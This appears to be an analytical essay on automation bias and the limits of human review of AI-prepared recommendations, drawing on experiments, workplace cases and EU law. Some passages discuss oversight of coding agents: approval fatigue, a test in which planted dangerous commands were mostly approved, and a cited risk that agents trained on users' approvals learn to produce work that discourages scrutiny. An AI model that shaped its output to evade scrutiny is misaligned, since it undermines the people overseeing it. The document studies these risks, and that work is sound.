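In *Automation Bias in Medicine* (Bond and colleagues, 2018), 30 doctors interpreted heart traces, sometimes with an automated diagnosis that was wrong half the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell from 85 to 42 per cent among doctors specialising in cardiology, and from 86 to 27 per cent among the others. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system.

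| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, and Romeo and Conti find broad agreement across the studies that professional experience protects people better than anything else. Yet even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Less experienced radiologists were more likely to accept a suggestion that rated the risk too high, but all the groups made errors of omission at similar rates. Training had a similar effect in Skitka's experiment, where it reduced the errors that come from acting on bad advice but made little difference to errors of omission.

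None of these systems was a language model. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested one in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT (OpenAI's GPT-4o model). For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

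Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given some faulty ones scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 7 to 21). If the planted errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, and not in the other three, the loss in the faulty cases was about twice as large. This experiment is the closest to the care-home case, because the professionals knew that the system could err, received written advice from a language model and were free to ignore it.

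The trial was also small and published as a preprint, and the doctors had no patients in front of them. GPT-4o is now an old model, and its successors probably make fewer errors of the kind the researchers planted. Fewer errors would reduce the harm but give doctors even less practice in finding them.

A more basic limitation is that every doctor in the trial had AI recommendations, so the comparison is between good advice and partly bad advice. Doctors with partly bad advice may do worse because it misled them or because they lacked the help the other group got. Only being misled would leave them worse off than having no AI. The radiologist table has the same limitation, because it compares right suggestions with wrong ones and gives no accuracy for radiologists working alone.

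Romeo and Conti's review cannot show how common automation bias is either. They looked for studies about automation bias or over-reliance and excluded studies of trust that did not address it, so the share of studies that found the bias is a poor guide to how often it occurs at work. They also left out preprints and conference papers, which include a good deal of research on how people use computers. They did not combine the results into a single estimate, and the studies differ too much in task and measure for one to mean much.

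### Cognitive surrender

An experiment that includes a no-AI condition can show whether faulty AI answers mislead people or merely fail to help them. *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports the logic-puzzle experiments in which participants accepted most of an AI assistant's faulty reasoning. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberation.

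Participants could consult the assistant, whose hidden instructions randomly determined whether it would answer each puzzle correctly. *The Rise of Gen AI and "Cognitive Surrender"* (Nicholson, 2026) reports that more than half of the participants consulted it, and those who did adopted its answer over 80 per cent of the time. Using it also made them more confident, including when they were wrong.

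*The AI Mind Trick*, a piece in Brian's Newsletter, reports in rounded figures that accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell by about 15 when it was wrong, compared with people working alone. The difference between right and wrong advice was therefore about 40 points, of which about 15 were harm. A trial that compared only right with wrong advice would have measured the 40-point difference without showing how much of it was harm.

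On these figures, the assistant improved results slightly even though it was wrong half the time. Half of the 25-point gain from correct advice minus half of the 15-point loss from wrong advice leaves a net gain of 5 points. If *q* is the share of puzzles the assistant gets right, it breaks even when 25*q* equals 15(1 − *q*), which is at 37.5 per cent. The threshold is this low partly because the puzzles have tempting wrong answers that many people give when working alone. A council officer who would usually decide correctly alone has less to gain from good advice and more to lose from bad, so the officer's break-even point would be much higher.

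Shaw and Nave also tested time pressure in one experiment and payment for correct answers in another. Their abstract reports that both changed how well people did overall, but faulty advice reduced accuracy under all conditions. People surrendered more if they trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less, or scored lower on fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems).

The theory goes further than the results. Psychologists often distinguish quick, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Shaw and Nave add artificial cognition outside the brain as System 3. According to an account from their own business school (Wharton Executive Education, 2026), they consider it as influential in today's decisions as intuition and deliberation. A simpler explanation of the same results could be that people often take advice without checking it, and that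 an AI system is now a convenient adviser. Showing that artificial advice has a distinctive effect would require comparing the assistant with an equally quick and fluent human adviser, which the experiments do not do.

The word "surrender" also makes an assumption about how participants reached their answers, since one who worked through a puzzle, got stuck and then took the assistant's answer would count the same as one who copied it at once. Layton and colleagues needed think-aloud records to tell such people apart. *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026) reports that the researchers call surrender "not inherently irrational", because relying on a system that is statistically better than oneself can improve results.

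Two features of the experiments limit the comparison with an official. The Algorithmic Bridge notes that the assistant was GPT-4o and that the researchers had it make errors deliberately. The participants also chose whether to ask for an answer, whereas the officer receives the recommendation to close the home without asking for it. Participants who consulted the assistant may have been those who found the puzzles hard, which would make them more likely than others to accept its answers.

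### People who refuse advice

People sometimes reject good advice from a machine, so a proposed answer does not always replace their own reasoning. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to make forecasts, for example about how well business students would perform, and to choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had seen the model at work, and had therefore seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had watched it do better than the person.

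Algorithm aversion and automation bias can both be real, because the experiments gave people different experiences. Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the model's errors, while Shaw and Nave's participants mostly had to work out for themselves whether the assistant was wrong. The order in which people see a system's strengths and weaknesses can also matter. In a study that Romeo and Conti describe, people who saw the strengths first relied on the system more and made more errors, whereas those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it. An officer is closer to Shaw and Nave's participants, because officers rarely get proof that they were wrong to close a care home. But if newspapers reported one embarrassing mistake by the system, the same officer might turn against it and reject sound recommendations too.

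People's opinions of advice also don't reliably predict whether they will follow it. In *Do as AI Say* (2021), Gaube and colleagues gave radiologists and other doctors diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labelled as AI, but still relied on it. If a council surveyed its officers and found them sceptical of AI, it could not conclude that they reviewed AI-prepared briefs critically.

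Some people follow advice only when it suits them, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call selective adherence in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. In their three experiments in the Netherlands, participants decided whether to renew teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants followed the prediction no more readily when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. The second, with 904 people, also varied the teachers' names. Participants were more likely to follow a low score and end the contract if the teacher's name sounded Moroccan rather than Dutch, and the source of the score again made no significant difference.

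Only the third experiment involved officials, and its 1,345 civil servants showed no selective adherence. It took place shortly after a national scandal in which the Dutch authorities used a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible but untested, and officials may differ from the public for other reasons, such as training. The evidence that officials follow advice selectively is therefore weaker than the evidence that people in general do.

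Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias in any of their three experiments. They defined it more strictly than most other studies do, as following an algorithm more than an equivalent human expert. People who defer equally to every adviser would show no bias by this measure, but such deference would still lead the care-home officer to approve the wrong closure. The finding counts against the idea that machines have special authority and suggests that a human assistant's recommendation might steer the officer just as far.

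In two other studies in Romeo and Conti's review, researchers found no automation bias and attributed their results to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. In *"Just Like I Thought"* (Selten and colleagues, 2023), Dutch police officers trusted AI recommendations more when they matched the officers' professional judgement. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation Bias in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a similar pattern among psychologists.

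Professionals like these still reason for themselves, because they use their own view to decide whether to accept the proposed answer. This is better than automation bias when their view is independent and usually right, but it gives little protection when they and the system are likely to make the same mistake. An officer who has long suspected the care home would readily accept a recommendation to close it and might question one to keep it open. If the suspicion came from the same inspectors' reports that the system used, the officer's agreement with the system would add almost nothing to the case for closure.

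So the third premise holds for some reviewers and some errors. The evidence is strongest for people with little relevant experience and for wrong answers they cannot easily compare with something else. The Allegheny hotline workers, who knew their cases from the calls, resisted some of the mistaken marks but still followed most of them.

### Bias, complacency and justified reliance

An officer may approve the wrong closure for very different reasons, and an auditor who sees only the approval could not tell which.

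| What is going on | What the officer does |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | Reads that the inspectors could not tell whether residents had received the doses, but accepts "37 missed doses" because the system reported it |
| Complacency | Leaves the inspectors' report closed because nothing has gone wrong with earlier briefs |
| Justified reliance | Leaves it closed because tests of the system make a serious error too unlikely to justify the search |
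| Tunnelling | Studies every page about missed doses and never considers that staff gave them |

Complacency means monitoring a system too little because one assumes it is working. Researchers disagree about whether it differs from automation bias. Romeo and Conti explain that some point to different causes, while others attribute both to the same limits on attention and judgement. For simplicity, Romeo and Conti use the terms interchangeably. The distinction is useful to a reviewer's employer, because complacency concerns what people look at, while automation bias can persist even when they look thoroughly. Records of which documents an officer opened might reveal complacency, but they would not show whether the officer opened the right page and discounted it.

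An officer who trusts the system out of complacency can look the same as one who trusts it with good reason, since both leave the report closed. The complacent officer has heard of no errors, which may mean only that nobody looked for any. Justified reliance requires evidence of how often the system errs in cases like this one, so a good record on parking permits would not justify trust in a brief about a care home.

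Justified reliance can end within a single case, as an invented calculation shows. Suppose that 95 per cent of the system's recommendations are sound. An officer with no other information should follow them, and will be wrong one time in twenty without having been biased. Now suppose that the officer reads a source and finds that it does not support the brief's main finding. If this happens with 1 per cent of sound recommendations and 50 per cent of unsound ones, the chance that this recommendation is sound becomes

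(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 28%

An officer who still approves because "the system is right 95 per cent of the time" gives too much weight to the system's record and too little to the evidence in hand. This is the clearest form of automation bias. The Skitka experiment is strong evidence of it because the students' gauges were always right. When a gauge contradicted the aid, the students should have concluded that the aid was wrong, whatever its record.

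The calculation also shows why automation bias alone does not explain the care-home case. The officer can give contrary evidence its proper weight only after finding it. If the council removed the recommendation from the brief, no proposed answer would steer the officer, who would have to work from the evidence to a conclusion. But the page would still be headed "missed doses", and the officer could still tunnel, spending the afternoon deciding how serious the failures were.

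## Human review at work: time, volume and authority

The care-home officer has an afternoon for one brief, which is more time than many reviewers get. Only evidence from workplaces can test the argument's fourth premise, that working conditions do not correct the tendencies described so far.

### What fits into a working day

In an eight-hour day, a reviewer with 60 cases has 8 minutes for each. Reading a 1,200-word brief at 250 words a minute takes 4.8 minutes, which leaves 3.2 minutes to open a source, think and record a decision. A reviewer with 600 cases has 48 seconds for each, enough to read 200 words, or a sixth of the brief, with no time left for the other steps.

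If *T* is the working day in minutes, *n* the number of cases, *w* the length of a brief in words and *r* the reading speed, the time left for checking each case is

*T*/*n* − *w*/*r*

With these figures, it reaches zero at 100 cases a day. Reviewers have nowhere near enough time to read the source documents. If the 400 pages of the care-home file average 300 words each, reading them takes the whole eight hours.

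An average can hide how a reviewer divides the time. A reviewer with 60 cases and 192 spare minutes a day could spend 48 minutes on each of four cases and none on the rest. That might work if those four concern care homes and the rest concern parking permits. It works less well when all 60 concern care homes, because the reviewer can't tell by looking which briefs have serious omissions.

Checking can also take much longer than reading. Hopkins's *If your AI risk register says ‘human review’, send it back* describes the court case *Arbuckle v Tanner*, in which AI-generated transcripts carried the name, registration number and signature of a real transcriber who had not transcribed or certified them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted the transcriber. Nobody could have done that in 3.2 minutes, or by reading the false transcripts more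 carefully.

Hopkins, who works in the UK public sector, also points out that organisations tend to overlook the time spent checking when they count what AI saves. In his example, a tool saves 10 minutes of drafting, and an experienced member of staff then spends 15 minutes checking the result. This may still be sensible, but at 60 cases a day, checking takes 15 hours, which is nearly two full-time reviewers' work.

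### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

From 2014, Polish job centres had to sort people who registered as unemployed into three profiles. A computer calculated each person's profile from details such as age and education and from their answers in an interview. The profile determined what help they could receive, and people in the third profile, supposedly the furthest from finding work, could receive very little. The computer added up points according to fixed rules, so this was automated preparation but not AI in today's sense.

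An adviser conducted the interview, saw the resulting profile and could change it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported in 2015 that advisers changed the profile in fewer than one case in 100. An override rate alone proves little, and it was unclear what a correct profile would have been. Advisers might also have influenced the profile by how they recorded answers, which would not have counted as an override.

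According to the foundation, advisers left profiles unchanged because they lacked time, feared how superiors would react or believed the computer was objective. Only the last of these reasons resembles automation bias. The EDPS noted that some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides. The labour ministry presented the tool as support for advisers, who kept the final say, but advisers who expect trouble for overriding it have less authority than the rules suggest.

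There is little sign of tunnelling here. The adviser met the unemployed person face to face and could learn things that the questionnaire did not ask about. An adviser who kept a wrong profile out of fear had already noticed the error, so paying closer attention would not have helped.

Poland abolished the profiling in 2019 because its Constitutional Tribunal had ruled in 2018 that the government should have set the rules on the data in a statute, not a ministerial regulation. The ruling did not depend on how rarely advisers changed a profile, so the abolition is not evidence that their review had failed.

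### Batches of insurance claims at Cigna

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

Cigna's software checked each claim against a list of the diagnoses for which the company would pay for that test or procedure. If the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, the claim went to a company doctor in a batch of proposed refusals. The doctor had the authority to refuse or pay the claim and could look up the patient's records. But a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that doctors signed the refusals without opening the records and could sign 50 in about ten seconds.

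Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that the software used simple sorting technology, not AI, and helped the company pay for routine procedures faster. It also said that nobody was denied care, because the review took place after treatment. However, a patient whose claim is refused may still have to pay the bill. In these replies, Cigna did not explain what a doctor could judge in 1.2 seconds.

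If ProPublica's figures are right, the review was a formality because the doctors barely looked at the claims, not because they were tunnelling. Even if a patient's records contained a good medical reason for the test, it could not change the decision of a doctor who never opened them.

Some claims arguably require no medical judgment. If a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses, a computer can apply that rule as well as a doctor can, and the doctor's signature adds only the appearance of a medical decision. But the codes are not enough to determine whether a particular patient needed the test. Giving the doctors more time would help only if they used it to open the records, and a process built around signing in batches gives them no reason to.

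### Developers and their software agents

Software developers can usually see far more of the preparation than the Cigna doctors looked at. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about working with AI agents that plan and carry out programming tasks. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and 16 used agents several times a week.

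Developers could read the agent's plan, its running account of its reasoning, a log of its actions, every line of code it changed and the results of any tests. They could also stop the agent or reject its work. Yet most never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning while it worked. They concentrated on reviewing the finished code, and relied on four shortcuts to review it.

| What developers relied on | How it can mislead them |
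|---|---|
| The agent's plan, as a guide to what it did | The agent may have departed from the plan |
| Passing tests, as proof that the code is correct | Tests cover only the situations someone thought of, and the agent may have written them |
| A quick look at summaries and selected parts of the code | Small errors may not show |
| The agent's judgement, when the subject is new to them | They may not recognise a mistake |

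Reviewing code from agents takes time partly because they write a great deal of it, and partly because developers understand code less well when they have not written it. One developer spent a long time working out how to change a font size. Corrections add to the work. An agent that fixes one fault may change other parts of the code, so the developer has to read everything again. If a full reading takes 20 minutes and the agent needs three rounds of correction, a thorough review takes 80 minutes.

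Some developers were more careful than these shortcuts suggest. One read and approved every line because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked. Others let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration, which is sensible when a mistake would do little harm. Several split large tasks into small ones so that they could check each result more easily. They changed their working conditions to make review possible, which counts against the fourth premise.

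Careful reading was not always enough. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding it "looked legit". The review probably took considerable effort, but the developer could easily have missed an error that only an experienced Go programmer would recognise. Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

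This case comes closest of the four to tunnelling. A developer who judges the code by the agent's plan, summary and tests relies only on material the agent prepared. But lack of time and unfamiliarity with the code also played a part, and the interviews cannot show how much each contributed.

The company gave no separate reply, but its researchers, Dhanorkar and colleagues, defended the developers' shortcuts as necessary adaptations to agents that produce more than anyone can fully inspect, not laziness. At first, one author had seen the shortcuts as risky, while another saw them as ways of coping. The study did not measure how many errors the shortcuts let through, so it cannot settle that disagreement. The participants were also experienced and mostly gave their agents small tasks, so less experienced people supervising longer tasks may do worse.

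### A corrected draft that never reached the court

In *JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes*, a Florida lawyer told an appeal court that he had found fabricated legal authorities in an AI-generated draft and removed them, but the court still received the uncorrected version.

On this account, the lawyer did what a reviewer should do. He could see the whole draft, check the authorities and change the text, and he noticed the errors. He showed no tunnelling or excessive trust in the AI. Hopkins sees a failure of version control, which means keeping track of which version of a document is current. Nothing tied the lawyer's approval to the file that went to the court. The office's process failed because his review, though effective, made no difference to what it filed.

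The account comes from the lawyer, who stood to benefit from it, and judges have rejected similar explanations. In a case involving the company MyPillow, one lawyer said his colleague had filed a draft by mistake (Michigan Public, 2025). The judge found that the two had not properly explained how the filing came to cite nonexistent cases, and fined each of them $3,000. In another case, a lawyer said he had filed an early draft and forgotten to remove quotation marks from paraphrases (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). The court treated the false quotations as misrepresentations, not drafting errors. Neither case shows that the JMOR lawyer's account was false, but a copy of the corrected draft, saved before the filing date, would be better evidence than his word.

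Fabricated authorities can also get through because nobody checks them. AALRR's *A plaintiff a defendant and a judge walk into an AI trap* describes a dispute over custody of a dog, in which a lawyer drafted the court's order and cited authorities that did not exist. Neither the parties nor the court checked the citations before the court issued the order. Finding an error doesn't guarantee a better check next time. The State Bar of Michigan summarises an appeal in which a lawyer used AI to help write a notice correcting false citations, and again failed to verify the citations.

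LaGrone (2026), in *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse*, reports that lawyers and people representing themselves in Florida must now certify that what they cite exists and is accurate, or face sanctions. This requirement gives them a stronger reason to check, but it would do less to prevent the mistake the JMOR lawyer described, because a lawyer could honestly certify the corrected version and still send the wrong file.

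### Approval fatigue

Reviewers in all four cases might have done better under other conditions, but conditions that suit a reviewer on the first day may not suit them months later. Repeated approval can wear down attention even within a single session.

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. People can receive so many of these requests that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Each approval may take only a second, so the number of requests can cause trouble even when the reviewer has plenty of time.

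According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. This could be sensible, because most of the requests are probably harmless. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they don't approve everything out of habit. The comparison is imperfect, because people may reject a plan that is safe but not what they wanted.

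Anthropic also ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid professional testers. During a coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

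The test has weaknesses. Anthropic used it to support a product that replaces most of these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment, with none of their own code at risk. Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the testers or the automated check wrongly rejected, so it is unclear how well either told dangerous commands from safe ones. The decline over a session may also partly reflect which testers reached 50 requests, since those who clicked through quickly would have got there sooner.

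Outside the test, many users have reduced permission requests themselves. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. A narrow rule for a harmless command can leave users more attention for important requests, but many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

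### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Besides fatigue, learning could explain the decline. After 50 harmless requests, a tester has learned that requests are usually harmless. A rested tester would learn the same thing, so a break would not necessarily restore vigilance.

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for a target in cluttered images. Participants missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Pilots in the cockpit experiments similarly missed more unexpected events when nothing unexpected had happened before. Neither task involved reading a brief, so applying these findings to the officer is an extrapolation.

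A reviewer might learn to ignore a useful warning sign. Suppose, for example, that two figures contradict each other in 50 per cent of wrong briefs and 5 per cent of sound ones.

| Share of briefs that are wrong | Chance that a brief with contradictory figures is wrong |
|---|---|
| 5% | 34% |
| 0.5% | 5% |

An officer who objects whenever a brief's figures contradict each other is right about one time in three with the less reliable system, but one time in twenty with the better one. Contradictory figures still distinguish wrong briefs from sound ones as well as before, but an officer using the better system may soon stop objecting after seeing many more false alarms than real errors.

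Fewer errors can get through even when the reviewer misses a larger share of them. Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations and the reviewer catches half, leaving 25. A better system makes only five errors, but the reviewer, now less watchful, catches 10 per cent, leaving 4.5 on average. The organisation is better off, but the review now catches an average of only half an error per 1,000 recommendations. If the organisation still assumed that the reviewer caught half of the errors, it would expect only 2.5 to remain. That mistake matters most when the remaining errors are serious, such as closing a care home without good reason.

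### Losing the skill that review needs

Lost skill is harder to restore than a tired reviewer's attention, which may recover overnight. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people stay competent to oversee an AI system by doing the work that the system takes over. In its example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them may become worse at noticing what a contract leaves out. The argument is plausible, but the essay offers no new evidence for it. Its claim that many overseers could no longer do the work themselves goes further than the sources it cites.

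Medicine provides more direct evidence. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared bowel examinations that doctors performed without AI, before and after four centres in Poland introduced it to help find growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the change and 22.4 per cent after it. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload might explain some of the fall. It also measured how well doctors found growths themselves, not how well they caught the AI's mistakes.

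In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) take a stronger position, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that extended use of AI agents wears down the attention, critical judgement and expertise needed to supervise them, and that developers should treat the needs of human overseers as no less important than the agents' capabilities.

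Their position paper reports no experiment of its own. It draws on the colonoscopy study, research on over-reliance, users' accounts of their own fatigue, and a study in which people who used a language model to write essays showed reduced brain connectivity. Brain activity during essay writing is a poor measure of whether someone can find errors in a brief. The paper also cites the interviews with developers, but Passi co-wrote both papers, so the agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

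It also relies on an older argument, the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, but the operator still has to take over when something unusual goes wrong. The argument gives good reason to expect skill loss, but it doesn't show how fast the loss happens or how much practice would prevent it.

The evidence supports the claims that people often scrutinise less when they use AI, and that doctors who work with it may get worse at doing the same task without it. It does not show that overseeing AI makes people worse at overseeing it. To show that, researchers would have to measure the same reviewers' detection rates over several months and compare them with those of similar reviewers who kept doing the work themselves.

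Experience could also have the opposite effect. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had learned what an agent usually gets right and wrong, and used that knowledge to guide the agent. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The first reply gives a reason to think adapting will be harder, but doesn't show that people will fail to adapt, and the second is a forecast.

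Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop, which they present as a risk, not an established effect. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agents may learn to produce work that discourages scrutiny. An experiment by Wen and colleagues makes this plausible, because training on human approval made models more convincing but no more accurate. The experiment did not test whether tired reviewers make the problem worse.

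New reviewers may never acquire the skill that their predecessors are losing. An officer who spent years comparing medication charts with medicine cupboards may know that a blank entry often means a missing signature. A successor who has only read briefs may have no reason to suspect this, and spending an afternoon on each case would not give them one.

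## What the law counts as real human involvement

An officer who has only read briefs has the same legal power to sign as one who spent years inspecting homes. The signature matters because people often have stronger rights against a decision made by a machine alone than against one made by a person with a machine's help. An organisation can therefore gain from putting a person at the end of the process even if that person contributes nothing, so courts and regulators have had to work out when to check whether the person who signed was really involved.

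### The word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention.

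An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can state their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

In guidelines first adopted in 2017, Europe's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely", under which one employee clicking "approve" would keep a process outside Article 22. They said an organisation can't escape the article by fabricating human involvement. Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision has to review it and consider all the relevant data. The Cigna doctors worked under American law, but a European insurer whose doctors signed refusals in 1.2 seconds each would struggle to meet this standard.

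The care-home officer comes closer to real involvement, having an afternoon for the case and full authority to decide it. But the officer never sees the nurse's report, which is relevant data. Few people who work with long files would meet a requirement to read every relevant page, so a court, which is not bound by the guidelines, would probably look for a reasonable effort.

### The SCHUFA judgment

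Article 22 would also be easy to avoid if one company could do the automated part and leave the decision to another. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates scores predicting, for example, whether someone will repay a loan. It bases each score on how people with similar characteristics have behaved, and sends the scores to lenders and other customers.

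A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

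The CJEU held that it was, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Article 22 applies only when a case meets three conditions.

| Condition | The court's reasoning |
|---|---|
| There is a decision | The term is broad and can include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness |
| It rests solely on automated processing | SCHUFA produced the score automatically |
| It has legal or similarly significant effects | A poor score leads banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases |

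The court rejected the alternative, which was to treat the score as a preparatory act and only the lender's refusal as a decision, because it would leave a gap in the law. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it would have decided nothing. OQ might still have a right to an explanation, but the lender could not give her one, because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA arrives at its scores.

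The court treated the score itself as the decision, so it did not have to examine what the lender's employees did. The employees became involved only after SCHUFA had produced the score, and their signatures could not make it less automated. A lender could change the legal position only by relying less on the score.

As a result, EU law prohibits scoring of this kind unless an exception applies. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant statute regulated how companies use scores, not how they produce them. The CJEU left that question to the German court.

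A week later, a comment in Verfassungsblog (2023) called it less clear that a score can be a decision, and pointed out that the CJEU had relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. Awkwardly, SCHUFA's duties then depend on what its customers do. The same score may be a decision if a bank follows it but only information if the bank weighs it against other evidence.

Banks that refuse nearly everyone with a poor score may have followed the score blindly, or they may have found the same unpaid debts themselves. Their refusal rate, like an override rate, therefore can't show on its own whether a human really decided. A court trying to establish that would need more evidence, but OQ needs to know how SCHUFA calculated her score in either case.

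### Why a brief is not a score

The court's reasoning could also apply to the care-home brief. If officers nearly always close a home when the brief recommends it, the recommendation is arguably the decision, even though an officer signs afterwards.

But a score is a single number, so anyone with the records can compare scores with refusals. A brief's influence is harder to measure, because an officer who rejects its recommendation may still rely on its "37 missed doses". A court that counted only how often officers followed the recommendation would treat that rejection as independence. To detect the influence of the brief's selection and framing of facts, the court would have to examine how officers established the facts in each case.

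The gap that worried the CJEU is also smaller here. The council has the brief and the full file, so it can tell the home which documents the brief cites. The council would be in the lender's position only if an outside supplier ran the system and kept its workings secret.

A more basic obstacle is that the GDPR protects people, and a company probably holds the licence. The residents are people, the medication charts contain their health data, and closure would force them to move. But the preamble to the GDPR describes the decisions covered by Article 22 as evaluating personal aspects of an individual, whereas the brief evaluates how a home manages medicines. Residents could still argue that the closure significantly affects them, but they might well lose. A decision that moves thirty frail people could therefore fall outside Article 22, even though the article covers the automatic refusal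 of an online credit application.

Article 22 would be easier to apply if the manager held the licence personally, and the right to state a point of view might then be the manager's most useful protection. The manager could reply that staff gave the doses and forgot to sign, and would probably remember that a nurse had come to count the stock. A second officer reading the same three pages could not add either fact.

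Article 22 may change. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects to the European Commission's proposal to move away from the general ban. The EDPS and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, want to keep the ban in principle, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. An early draft from the member states in the Council appeared to drop the change, which the digital-rights network EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states have since agreed a negotiating position on the GDPR, but talks with the European Parliament can begin only when Parliament has one too, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until the member states and Parliament agree on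 a change, the CJEU's interpretation stands.

### Article 14 and awareness of automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made without a human. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output.

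According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), this appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act names no other cognitive bias, and the legislative history doesn't explain why it singles out this one. In an earlier opinion, the European Parliament cited experiments in which people trusted AI over their own judgement and warned that relying on AI could deprive them of chances to practise their skills, but the final recitals include no such explanation.

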